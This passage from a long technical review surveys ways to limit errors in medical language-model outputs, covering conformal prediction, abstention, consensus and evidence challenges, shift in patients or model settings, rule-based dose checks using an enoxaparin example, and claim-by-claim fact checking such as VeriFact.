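*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) tested an error limit on a more routine task, extracting facts from documents. GPT-4.1 extracted drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 official US drug labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick also extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated. Each extraction's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The system accepted extractions with confidence above a threshold and sent the rest to a person.

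GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most parts of the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. Its expected calibration error was 0.018 on the labels and 0.147 on the reports. Labels follow a fixed format, while radiologists write in shorthand full of hedges such as "cannot exclude". A correction fitted to one kind of document would therefore make the model's confidence less accurate on the other.

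Only 2.3% of the label extractions were wrong, so with a 5% error limit and a single threshold for all sections, the system accepted everything. But in the section on use in children, 25.7% of extractions were wrong. That section supplied under 2% of all extractions but about a fifth of the errors. When Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each section, the system rejected every extraction about use in children, 60% of those about drug interactions and 42% of those about contraindications, which are the sections where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

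On the X-ray reports, no threshold met a 5% error limit for either model. At a 10% limit, the system accepted about 80% of Llama's extractions and 41% of GPT-4.1's. The two models extracted findings about equally well, but Llama's confidence better separated right extractions from wrong ones. Among the accepted extractions, 13.0% of Llama's and 12.4% of GPT-4.1's were wrong, so both exceeded the limit. Shrestha and Kim describe the limit as guaranteed, but they chose the lowest threshold that met it on the checked half of the data, without a safety margin. The same procedure failed in more than half of Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests.

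### Giving the model the option to abstain

The methods so far leave the decision to software outside the model, but the model itself can also decline to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MedAbstain, which is built from about 2,000 medical exam questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini has removed the most important fact, and one with both changes. The study used conformal prediction with a 90% target and measured the model's uncertainty by the size of the prediction sets.

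Across the models tested, adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did. Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain matters more for safety than missing information. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

Part of that result is arithmetic, because an extra option gives every set one more candidate to include. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini's sets grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, as expected if they already contained every option. The most accurate model, GPT-4.1, also showed the opposite pattern. Without step-by-step reasoning, its sets averaged 2.41 options for the original questions, 2.72 with the option to abstain and 3.28 with the key fact removed. GPT-4o showed a similar but smaller difference.

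The models' abstention rates are more informative. On questions from AMBOSS, a private question bank that supplied about half of the test, the four OpenAI models never abstained, even when the key fact was missing. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of the unaltered questions when it reasoned step by step, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Annotators who checked 49 altered questions thought a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained on five of those 38, and on two others where abstaining was unnecessary.

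The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included a statement that one of the options was correct and an instruction to make a best effort to select it, which discourages abstaining. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the two extremes show that a hospital can't assume a model will use an option to abstain sensibly. It would have to measure how often the model abstains on cases it could have answered and on cases nobody could.

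### How a consensus formed

Repeated answers can all agree and still be wrong, and a threshold on agreement lets every such error through. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried to catch these errors in *Unanimously Wrong* by examining how the answers came to agree.

One system asks Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for eight answers with reasons. If the answers differ, the system looks up medical documents on the point of disagreement and asks again, for up to eight rounds, stopping as soon as all eight answers agree. The final answers therefore almost always agree completely, so their level of agreement does not help identify wrong answers. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, final agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

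The number of rounds was more informative. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Among questions that took four rounds, 58% of the answers were wrong. A score that combined 34 features of the process had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for first-round agreement alone, so most of the improvement came from using the first vote instead of the last.

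First-round agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones among the 746 unanimous questions, because it is the same for all of them. For these, Wang and colleagues added two checks. The first measures whether the eight written conclusions support one another, since a model that is guessing may invent a different justification each time. In the second, the system searches for evidence against the unanimous answer, shows it to the model and asks for eight new answers. Across three sets of exam questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. On MedQA, telling the model to argue the other side without showing it evidence changed none of the 746 majority answers, so the evidence caused these changes.

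All ten answers about the breathless woman gave the standard enoxaparin dose. A search for evidence against that dose would probably find the rule about kidney function. But the challenge left between 73.5% and 86% of wrong majority answers unchanged, depending on the set of questions, so an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

Wang and colleagues then set an error limit separately for questions with and without first-round agreement. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, about a third of all questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The error rate for all the unanimous questions was 13.4%, so answering every one would also have met the limit. The system withheld nearly half of them because about 373 checked cases were too few to show that a rate of 13.4% is below 15%. With 875 checked cases, it answered 89%. With a limit of 10%,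 it answered no questions using the smaller number of checked cases and only 22% of the unanimous questions using the larger number.

The search for opposing evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds to generate the first answers. This is too slow for the doctor in the emergency department, who has about a minute.

### When patients, hospital or model change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the checked ones and that the model treats both alike. If either changes, the guarantees can fail without any visible sign. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests eight small models at 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory. For each model, the questions stayed fixed and only these two settings changed.

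On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, coverage was 90.2% when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When the models were calibrated at any other combination of settings and then run at a temperature of 0.5 and low precision, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and to 50.8% for the worst combination. The drop was smaller on three easier tests, where average coverage ranged from 83% to a few points below the target. The effect varied too much between models to be predicted from the settings alone.

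In the breathless woman's case, for example, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 30% at temperature 1, above the 25% cut-off calculated earlier. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that probability to 20%, so pneumonia drops out of the set, even though the patient and the model's knowledge are unchanged.

A new group of patients changes the cases a model is given. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, imitated such a change by setting the threshold on one exam subject and testing it on another. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For every model, coverage was well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it was well below on more than half.

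Their repair gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. A program learns to tell the two groups apart from their text, and each old case i gets the weight

w_i = [p_i / (1 − p_i)] × (number of old cases / number of new cases)

where p_i is the program's probability that the case belongs to the new group. Instead of counting scores up to a rank, one adds up their weights until they reach a share 1 − a of the total, after adding the largest weight once more to the total as a reserve. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule with n + 1.

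The method needs only the text of the new cases, not their answers, and a hospital has that text from the first day. It raised the median coverage of every model, though it also made the sets somewhat larger. But if few old cases resemble the new ones, most of the checking effort is wasted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old cases have a weight of 18 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.1. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 cases are equivalent to only about 61 equally weighted cases.

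The weights also can't correct for a difference that doesn't show in the text. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the same predicted risk of 50% was right at one and far too high at the other. Similar notes would then have different correct answers at the two hospitals, and weights based only on the notes couldn't fully correct the threshold.

| What changes | Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
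| Temperature or precision | Find the threshold for each setting and use the one that keeps the most candidates | A run of the checked cases at every setting |
| Patients or types of question | Weight old cases by their similarity to new ones | Text from the new setting, and similar cases that have similar answers |
| Model version | Run the new version on the old checked cases and set a new threshold | Patients who still resemble the old ones |
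| Patients and correct answers | Check new cases and start again | New labels, often hundreds |

The first repair restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but with larger sets. Mixing all the settings in one calibration did not work on MMLU-Pro, where coverage was 69%. The third follows from the method itself. The correct diagnoses of past patients don't change when a supplier updates its model, so the hospital can reuse them unless the new version has trained on them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a new scanner or a different mix of cases invalidates a guarantee and that the hospital must then label cases and set the threshold again, though they did not test such a change.

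A hospital can detect a large failure by checking a sample of new cases. If coverage has fallen from 90% to 64%, about 36 of 100 prediction sets will miss the correct answer instead of 10. The hospital would need to check well over a thousand cases to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 87%.

### Deciding what counts as an acceptable answer

A guarantee limits only what its designers counted as errors. Unlike exam answers, radiology reports can be acceptable in many different wordings, so researchers often use programs to assess them. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs with radiologists. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google, wrote ten reports for each of 97 patients' chest X-rays. Two radiologists looked at the images and rated each report in 12 categories,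 such as the heart's outline or fluid around the lungs. They marked whether each category was relevant for the patient and whether the report got it right. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every relevant category, and 39.4% of the 970 reports were.

The researchers then scored the same reports with 14 automatic measures and correlated each patient's average score with the share of acceptable reports. GREEN, which counts clinically significant errors, had the highest correlation, at 0.70. Most of the other correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. CheXbert, which earlier studies of conformal prediction had used to define an acceptable report, had a correlation of −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

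CheXbert reduces the new report and the original hospital report to lists of findings and compares them. If the original is wrong, a correct new report loses points, and the radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable. CheXbert also counts all differences equally, so missing a collapsed lung lowers the score as much as inventing a minor change in a bone. A program that compared the breathless woman's enoxaparin dose with the standard dose would fail in a similar way, because it would accept 80 mg every 12 hours.

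Kontogeorgis and colleagues also set conformal thresholds using CheXbert's judgments, then used the radiologists' ratings to check whether the resulting sets contained an acceptable report. The target was for 70% of sets to contain one. One method kept about five of the ten reports per patient and reached 67% to 68%, while another kept nearly all ten and reached 75% to 76%. With 97 patients, a shortfall of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. A set of five reports will often include an acceptable one however a program chose them, so this result doesn't show that CheXbert's judgments are sound. The weak correlation is better evidence about those judgments, and it suggests that a guarantee based on them limits the wrong error.

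Using the radiologists' own judgments to set the threshold corrects the definition but gives little help in choosing a report. At the same 70% target, the method now kept an average of 8.6 of the ten reports, up from about five. The radiologist would have to read nearly all of them, knowing only that at least one was probably acceptable. The researchers had just 77 patients for setting each threshold, so more ratings might reduce the number of reports kept. The definition also matters for the drug labels and medical image questions above, where GPT-5-mini judged which outputs were correct. An error limit of 5% or 20% in those studies limits errors as judged by GPT-5-mini.

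## Rule-based checks

All ten answers about the breathless woman's enoxaparin gave 80 mg every 12 hours, so an agreement threshold would have accepted the dose. A rule-based check is a fixed test that an output either passes or fails. A few lines of code can reject this dose, because the drug's label sets a lower maximum for patients with kidney function like hers. *User Beware* (2026), a case series on dosing for kidney patients, explains that models need such checks because they produce doses by imitating examples in their training text unless developers make them calculate.

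### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the model writes "Start Lovenox 80 mg under the skin twice daily". A checker handles this in four steps:

1. Extract the claim into fields: drug, dose, frequency, route and purpose. The patient's weight and kidney function come from the medical record.
2. Normalise names and units. Lovenox becomes enoxaparin, "twice daily" becomes every 12 hours, and a weight of 176 pounds becomes 80 kg.
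3. Apply every rule that concerns this drug.
4. Pass the output, block it, correct it or refer it to a person.

The rule for step 3 is in the official US label, and a dosing chart from the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, CMS's *Enoxaparin*, reproduces it. To treat a clot in a hospital patient, the standard dose is 1 mg per kg of body weight every 12 hours, or 1.5 mg per kg once a day. If the kidneys clear less than 30 millilitres a minute, the dose is 1 mg per kg once a day. The code calculates

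daily dose per kg = dose × (24 / hours between doses) / weight = 80 × (24 / 12) / 80 = 2 mg

The daily limit is 2 mg per kilogram for most patients and 1 mg per kilogram for those with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min. Her clearance is 25 mL/min, so the dose fails the check. A rule based only on her weight would have passed it. A rule that only required a single injection a day would catch this error, but it would pass 120 mg once a day, the standard alternative for her weight, which is 50% more than she should get.

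The right limit also depends on whether the drug is meant to treat a clot or prevent one, so the checker needs that information as an input. For prevention, the chart lists 30 mg once a day for patients with such poor kidney function.

The failed check shows that the dose and the kidney value don't fit together, but not which one is wrong. If someone mistyped the kidney value, the original dose was right, and having the software change it to 80 mg once a day would leave a dangerous clot undertreated. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025) therefore recommends sending every alert to a clinician and never changing a prescription automatically.

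### Errors before any rule applies

Even a correct rule can be applied to the wrong input. If software extracts each of six fields correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets all six right in 0.99⁶ = 94% of outputs. Missing fields are worse than wrong ones if the checker skips rules it can't apply. For example, "Continue her blood thinner at the usual treatment dose" has no number to compare with a limit, so such a checker would pass it. It would be safer to refer the output for review.

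In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, for example, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn Japanese reports of suspected side effects, sent to the drug company GSK, into English summaries. Experts reviewed 210 of the summaries and found errors in drug names in 59%.

The researchers' main check looks up drug names in the Japanese report and the English summary, using a dictionary that links brand names to generic ones, and flags any drug that appears in only one of them. For example, it flags heparin if the report mentions only enoxaparin but the summary mentions both. In a random sample of 20 cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had invented. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if each case had contained one invented name, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share missed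 would be about 14%.

The check could still miss misspelled drug names. If a summary has "enoxaparin" in one sentence and "enoxiparin" in another, the check finds no error, because the correct name matches the source and the misspelling isn't in the dictionary. The same method worked badly for side effects. Many terms had no match even in the reference translations, perhaps because people describe side effects in ordinary words, so a strict rule would raise many false alarms.

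Hakim and colleagues also highlighted words where the model's next-token probabilities were spread out, as a sign of uncertainty. On average, the more accurate summaries had more of this apparent uncertainty, the opposite of what a reviewer would expect.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest rules set a plausible range. An oxygen saturation of 104% is impossible, and a heart rate of 15 in someone who is walking almost certainly comes from a faulty sensor. *Semantic Web technologies in sensor-based personal health monitoring systems* (Nzomo and Moodley, 2023) reviewed 43 monitoring systems. Two had rules for minimum and maximum values, and a third removed unusual values, such as readings outside the range the device can measure.

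A rule can also limit how fast a reading changes:

|new reading − previous reading| / seconds between them ≤ limit

A rule-based check can limit how fast a recorded heart rate may change. If the limit is 5 beats per minute per second, a jump from 72 to 160 beats per minute in four seconds fails, because the heart rate rose by an average of 22 beats per minute each second. Some abnormal heart rhythms start just as suddenly, so the software should ask for another measurement instead of deleting the reading. This check would not catch a plausible but invented value, such as a heart rate of 72 that a language model supplies when the wristband's signal is too poor to use.

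Interaction rules look for dangerous pairs of drugs. Metoprolol and verapamil both slow the heart, and together they can slow it too much. GPT-4 missed several important interactions in simulated cases, according to *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, while a lookup finds any pair that is in its table. *CLIN-LLM* (2026), a system that proposes treatments, looks up drug pairs through RxNorm, a US government catalogue of medicines, and a hit triggers a revision or a warning to a pharmacist. It also gives each proposed treatment a score:

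score = λ × text similarity + (1 − λ) × (1 − interaction risk − antibiotic violation)

A weighted sum like this lets a high similarity score offset a dangerous combination. With λ = 0.8, a treatment with a similarity of 0.9 and an interaction risk of 1 scores 0.72, while one with a similarity of 0.6 and an interaction risk of 0 scores 0.68. A hard limit on interaction risk should therefore be applied outside the sum, as in the separate lookup.

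Other rules state what a diagnosis requires. If the answer calls the woman's lung clot "confirmed", a rule can require a scan report that shows one. Some criteria depend on sensor readings. *DrHouse* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient with stomach trouble who guesses a heart rate of 130, which leads GPT-4 to suggest an overactive thyroid. Given the sensor's reading of 69, it correctly diagnoses gastritis. The paper gives the normal range as 60 to 100 beats per minute in one place and 60 to 120 in another. The breathless woman's heart rate of 112 is too fast by the first range but normal by the second, so choosing the threshold is a medical decision.

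Some contradictions within an answer need no medical knowledge to detect. For example, "80 mg every 12 hours, for a total of 80 mg a day" is wrong for any drug. Others require a medical rule. An answer might describe a patient's kidney function as severely reduced and then give the standard dose.

Finally, ordinary code can recalculate a clinical score. Kidney clearance is itself usually an estimate, and a common formula for it, Cockcroft–Gault, uses the level of creatinine (a waste product) in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. For a woman,

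clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

For a 61-year-old patient who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL, this gives 24.9. If the model had written 52, the code would expose the mistake. Many laboratories outside the US would report the same creatinine as 265 micromoles per litre, so the software has to convert the units first. The code can also be wrong, as was the script behind one of the faulty answers in MedCalc-Bench.

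### MEDIC, a checker in a working pharmacy

Prescribers often write directions in shorthand, and pharmacy technicians retype them for patients, for example as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, which Amazon Pharmacy uses to suggest the wording. Hundreds of text rules first clean up abbreviations and spelling. A small language model picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra instructions, and code then fills gaps from a catalogue of medicines and assembles the sentence.

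MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of these five conditions holds:

- A field conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
- A field has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

In testing, the extraction step made six mistakes in 160,484 fields. But the researchers made the test directions by recombining pieces of real ones, as they had done for most of the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the step handles unfamiliar wording.

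The more useful test compared suggestions for 1,200 real prescriptions. The researchers counted those that would have caused a near-miss, an error that someone catches before it reaches the patient. A language model trained on 1.5 million past directions, with no stop rules, had 1.51 times as many as MEDIC. The best version of Claude, a general model that had seen ten examples, had 4.38 times as many. (Today's models are much stronger than the Claude of that time.)

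MEDIC's advantage over the trained model came from its stop rules. It withheld a suggestion in about 20% of cases, a figure that Amazon rounded to the nearest 20% for confidentiality. In the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion, the trained model had 0.58 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. For every 100 near-misses from MEDIC, the trained model had about 151, with 58 in the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion and 93 in the cases where it didn't. The roughly one-fifth of cases stopped by the rules therefore contained about 60% of the trained model's near-misses. Combining the trained model's suggestions with MEDIC's stop rules would apparently have worked better than either system alone.

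After Amazon put MEDIC into use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison with an older system, so other changes may have contributed. The measure includes only errors that a pharmacist noticed.

MEDIC can also compare what a technician typed with what the prescriber wrote. In a test, it flagged 95.1% of past near-misses, though Pais and colleagues acknowledge that it performed differently in daily use. Every case in that test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often MEDIC would flag a correct direction.

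None of MEDIC's five stop rules uses the patient's weight or kidney function. The direction "Inject 80 mg under the skin every 12 hours" has a verb, a dose, a route and a frequency, so MEDIC would probably suggest it even if the dose were wrong for that patient. The pharmacist would then have to notice the error.

### Fifteen rules applied to five models

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, applied the same 15 rules to the replies of five models. Each model had to attach a card to its reply with seven fields, such as the type of advice, its confidence and any missing information. One rule immediately blocks a reply if the model looked up the wrong patient's record. Another flags a reply that gives a drug dose but is labelled as general education on its card. A third compares two versions of a case and flags advice that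 becomes more specific when information is removed. After most violations, the software sends the model instructions for fixing the reply, and the model gets up to two more attempts before the case goes to a clinician.

The table shows results for 200 artificial cases. With referral, the user gets a message to consult a clinician in place of every reply that the checker blocks or refers. Without referral, the user gets the original reply.

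| Model | Violations, no checker | Replies the checker passed | Violations reaching users, with referral | Violations reaching users, without referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 65.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 88.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

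With referral, all five models look safe, but Qwen does so because nearly four in five of its cases go to a clinician. Fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded, mainly because its cards were often malformed and the repair step needs a readable one. Its last figure is higher than its first, so the two probably count violations slightly differently. Extra training can also lead to malformed cards. When the researchers trained Llama 8B on safety examples, its violations without a checker rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three tests because it started to break the card's format.

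The low violation rates are also partly circular, because a checker that withholds rule-breaking replies will deliver few of them. A better test is whether the delivered replies were medically sound. The researchers ran a larger model, Llama 70B, on 2,935 cases based on real hospital visits, and with referral the violation rate was 0.0%. An emergency physician then reviewed 30 of the passing replies and judged five potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The five included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. Because only one physician reviewed only 30 replies, the true share of potentially harmful replies could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

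In 20 other cases, the checker had blocked the reply and the physician saw only the message that replaced it. The study therefore can't show how many of the blocked replies were harmless.

### How earlier monitoring systems handled uncertainty

Simple rules give yes-or-no answers even when the evidence is vague or incomplete. Only 19 of the 43 monitoring systems that Nzomo and Moodley reviewed dealt with uncertainty. The most common method, used by seven systems, was to clean the data by removing missing or invalid readings or replacing them, for example with an average or the previous value. Replacement keeps the software running, but it hides the gap from the user unless the system marks the value as a substitute.

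Five systems used fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp boundary with degrees of membership. With a sharp limit, a heart rate of 100 is normal and 101 is fast, but in fuzzy logic both are mostly normal and slightly fast, so a tiny change in the reading has only a small effect. In Nzomo and Moodley's example, a heart rate of 80 is 75% "normal", 20% "fast" and 5% "slow". The percentages describe how well each word fits the known heart rate and are not probabilities.

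Two systems used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a condition from linked causes and symptoms. In one, experts supplied the probabilities for sudden kidney injury. Another system used defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless there is an exception. This suits enoxaparin dosing, because the standard dose applies unless the patient's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min.

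### Joining a language model to logic

*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its example is a 58-year-old smoker whose chest feels heavy when he climbs stairs. A language model extracts facts from the doctor's note, such as chest pain, exertion and a normal level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle). A second pass removes facts that the note doesn't support. Each symptom then gets a weight between 0 and 1, based on words such as "mild" and on similar past cases.

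The rules are in Prolog, a programming language for logic. One of them concludes that the patient has stable angina (chest pain on exertion, caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle) if there is chest pain, exertion, a risk factor and no elevated troponin. The system then combines how strongly the rules support each disease d (ρ_d) with how common the disease is (π_d):

P(d) = ρ_d π_d / Σ_k ρ_k π_k

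Suppose the rules support a lung clot in the breathless woman at 0.8 and pneumonia at 0.6, and pneumonia is five times as common. The system then gives the clot a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 × 5) = 21%. But it looks up how common a disease is only by age, sex and region, which doesn't account for a recent knee operation that makes clots far more likely. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of her symptoms given each disease, and the system uses the strength of a rule instead. Only a comparison with real outcomes could show whether the resulting percentages are calibrated.

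The printed rules have two further problems. The first is that in Prolog, "no elevated troponin" holds whenever the program can't find an elevated value. If nobody measured the man's troponin, the program would still return a diagnosis of stable angina, although he might be having a heart attack. The second is that a rule with three weighted symptoms could never apply. A rule's strength must be above 0.4 and can't exceed the smallest weight among its conditions, so all three weights would have to be above 0.4. By the published formula, however, the weights of all symptoms add up to only 1. The working program presumably differs from the formula.

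Fan and colleagues compared their system, which uses GPT-4o for extraction, with GPT-4o alone. The system's first choice was right for 44.8% of artificial patient descriptions and 57.2% of hospital records, compared with 39.0% and 53.3% for GPT-4o. Rules alone scored 37.4% on the artificial descriptions. Adding both fuzzy weights and probabilities helped more than adding either one.

On questions that patients had sent to an online medical service, GPT-4o led 48.6% to 42.0%. Its lead shrank to 49.9% against 47.0% after the researchers removed unsuitable questions, including those about diseases missing from their rules. Removing these questions is a reasonable way to study the rules, but patients will also ask about diseases that aren't in the database.

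These results show that adding rules to an old model can improve its diagnoses when the symptoms are clear. The researchers measured accuracy, not how often a rule stopped a harmful error, so the results don't show that the system prevents dangerous answers. GPT-4o also judged the extracted symptoms and found errors in only 0.65% to 1.28% of them, but it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. When the researchers call a conclusion "formally verifiable", they mean that it follows from the facts and rules, which may themselves be wrong.

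### Where fixed rules fail

Rules catch only the errors that someone foresaw. None of the 15 rules applied to a missed neurological emergency, and adding a rule for each such case would never cover all of medicine.

Rules also go out of date. US regulators approved enoxaparin in 1993, but the label has described the lower dose for poor kidney function only since 2004, according to the safety notice *Lovenox (enoxaparin sodium injection)*. A checker with rules from 2003 would have passed the woman's dose. One current version of the label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), is version 21. MEDIC's catalogue adds new drug codes every day to stay current, and a hospital that writes its own rules needs someone to keep them up to date too.

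A sharp threshold can be arbitrary for patients close to it. With a creatinine of 2.4, the woman's estimated clearance would be 31 and the standard dose would pass. At 2.5, her clearance would be just under 30 and the permitted daily dose would be halved. The label in NDCList's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection* recommends no dose change for patients with a clearance between 30 and 50, but says doctors should watch them closely for bleeding. A good checker would therefore pass the standard dose at a clearance of 31 with a warning.

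Rules can contradict each other when a patient has several diseases. If the woman also had a bleeding stomach ulcer, one rule would call for a blood thinner and another would forbid it. Software can give one rule priority, but the right choice depends on how dangerous the clot and the bleeding are for her, so such a conflict is a good reason to refer.

False alarms increase with the number of rules. If each of 50 rules independently flags 0.5% of sound answers by mistake, about 22% of sound answers (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) trigger at least one false alarm. Tests should therefore include cases where nothing is wrong. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that review kidney patients' medicines. Of its 100 invented cases, 75 lack a treatment the patient should have, and 25 are decoys with nothing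 wrong.

### What a narrow rule does well

The usual reply to these objections is that a rule can be useful without covering all of medicine. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, describes narrow tasks such as screening directions for errors as more practical in the near term than fully autonomous drug-safety reasoning, partly because people can check the results against a fixed standard.

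The enoxaparin rule flags the wrong dose whenever the fields are correct. Neither the model's confidence nor its repeated answers revealed that error. Like the fixed health-age formula, the rule gives the same result for the same input. A pharmacist can also read the rule and trace it to a line in the drug's label.

A programmer can also test such a rule exhaustively. Whole-number weights from 40 to 150 kg and clearances from 5 to 120 millilitres a minute make 12,876 combinations. A computer can run the rule on all of them in well under a second, but nobody can test a language model on every way a doctor might describe those patients.

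## Checks against source documents and by other models

A programmer can write a rule to check an enoxaparin dose, but can't write one for every sentence of a discharge summary. A hospital therefore needs a person or another language model to check free text against the evidence.

### One claim at a time

Suppose the breathless woman recovers and a language model writes: "A CT scan confirmed a pulmonary embolism. She received enoxaparin 80 mg every 12 hours. She has a history of asthma." A checker handles this text in three steps:

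1. Split it into claims that can each be true or false.
2. For each claim, retrieve the passages of her record that are closest to it in meaning or wording.
3. Give a model the claim and the passages, and have it label the claim supported, contradicted or not addressed.

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A CT scan confirmed a pulmonary embolism | A radiology report of a clot in a lung artery | Supported |
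| She received 80 mg every 12 hours | A drug chart with 80 mg once a day | Contradicted |
| She has a history of asthma | Nothing about asthma | Not addressed |

The last two claims need different responses. Someone has to correct the dose, but the asthma may be invented, or she may have mentioned it and nobody wrote it down.

This procedure tests only whether the text matches the record, so it can miss a wrong treatment. If a doctor had followed the model's original advice, the drug chart would show 80 mg every 12 hours and the second claim would count as supported, even though the dose was twice her maximum. To catch that error, the checker must also retrieve the drug label or a guideline. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a checker that compares the claims in a medical answer with newly retrieved passages, then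 rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.

The first step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that together they showed no heart problem and no infection around the eyes. The splitting model turned this into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection. This step can also drop claims, which then go unchecked. *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes, shows that models differ widely in how many facts they extract.

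### VeriFact and the clinicians who disagreed

The ultrasound example comes from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which tested the procedure on the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by a doctor and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. The same model then split the summaries and the records into short statements, and labelled each summary statement by comparing it with up to 50 statements retrieved from the records. According to the published dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the label "not supported" covers statements that the record contradicts and those it supports only in part.

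Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 claims and sentences, and the majority label became the reference. They spent 1,618 hours on this, about two and a half minutes per label. For the model-written summaries, the results were:

| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

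HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the final version of the study. Chung and colleagues take the results to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the two columns measure different things. When two clinicians disagree, either may be wrong, while a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. Suppose each clinician picks the right one of two labels with probability p, independently of the others. Two of them then agree with probability

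p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 88.5% implies that p is about 94%, and an agreement of 84.7% implies that p is about 92%. By this rough calculation, VeriFact is about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

High overall agreement is also easy to achieve when most claims are supported, as they were in the model-written summaries. One of the best versions of VeriFact never applied the label "not addressed" to a sentence from those summaries.

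The clinicians seldom agreed about unsupported claims, which are the claims a hospital would use the system to find. Among claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was 31% to 34%. When one of three clinicians dissents, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%, so all three must rarely have given a claim that label. Many of the reference labels for such claims were decided by a two-to-one vote, so when VeriFact differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. No experiment using labels like these could show that a checker finds 95% of unsupported claims.

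The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's agreement with the reference more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware could handle. VeriFact can't detect omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. It also treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes copied from note to note.

### Reverse Probing

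Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, look for unsupported words without splitting the text or generating anything new. They run a finished summary through a language model twice, once with the hospital notes and once without. Each time, the model calculates how probable every token of the summary is, given the tokens before it. The simplest comparison is

change = ln(probability with the notes) − ln(probability without them)

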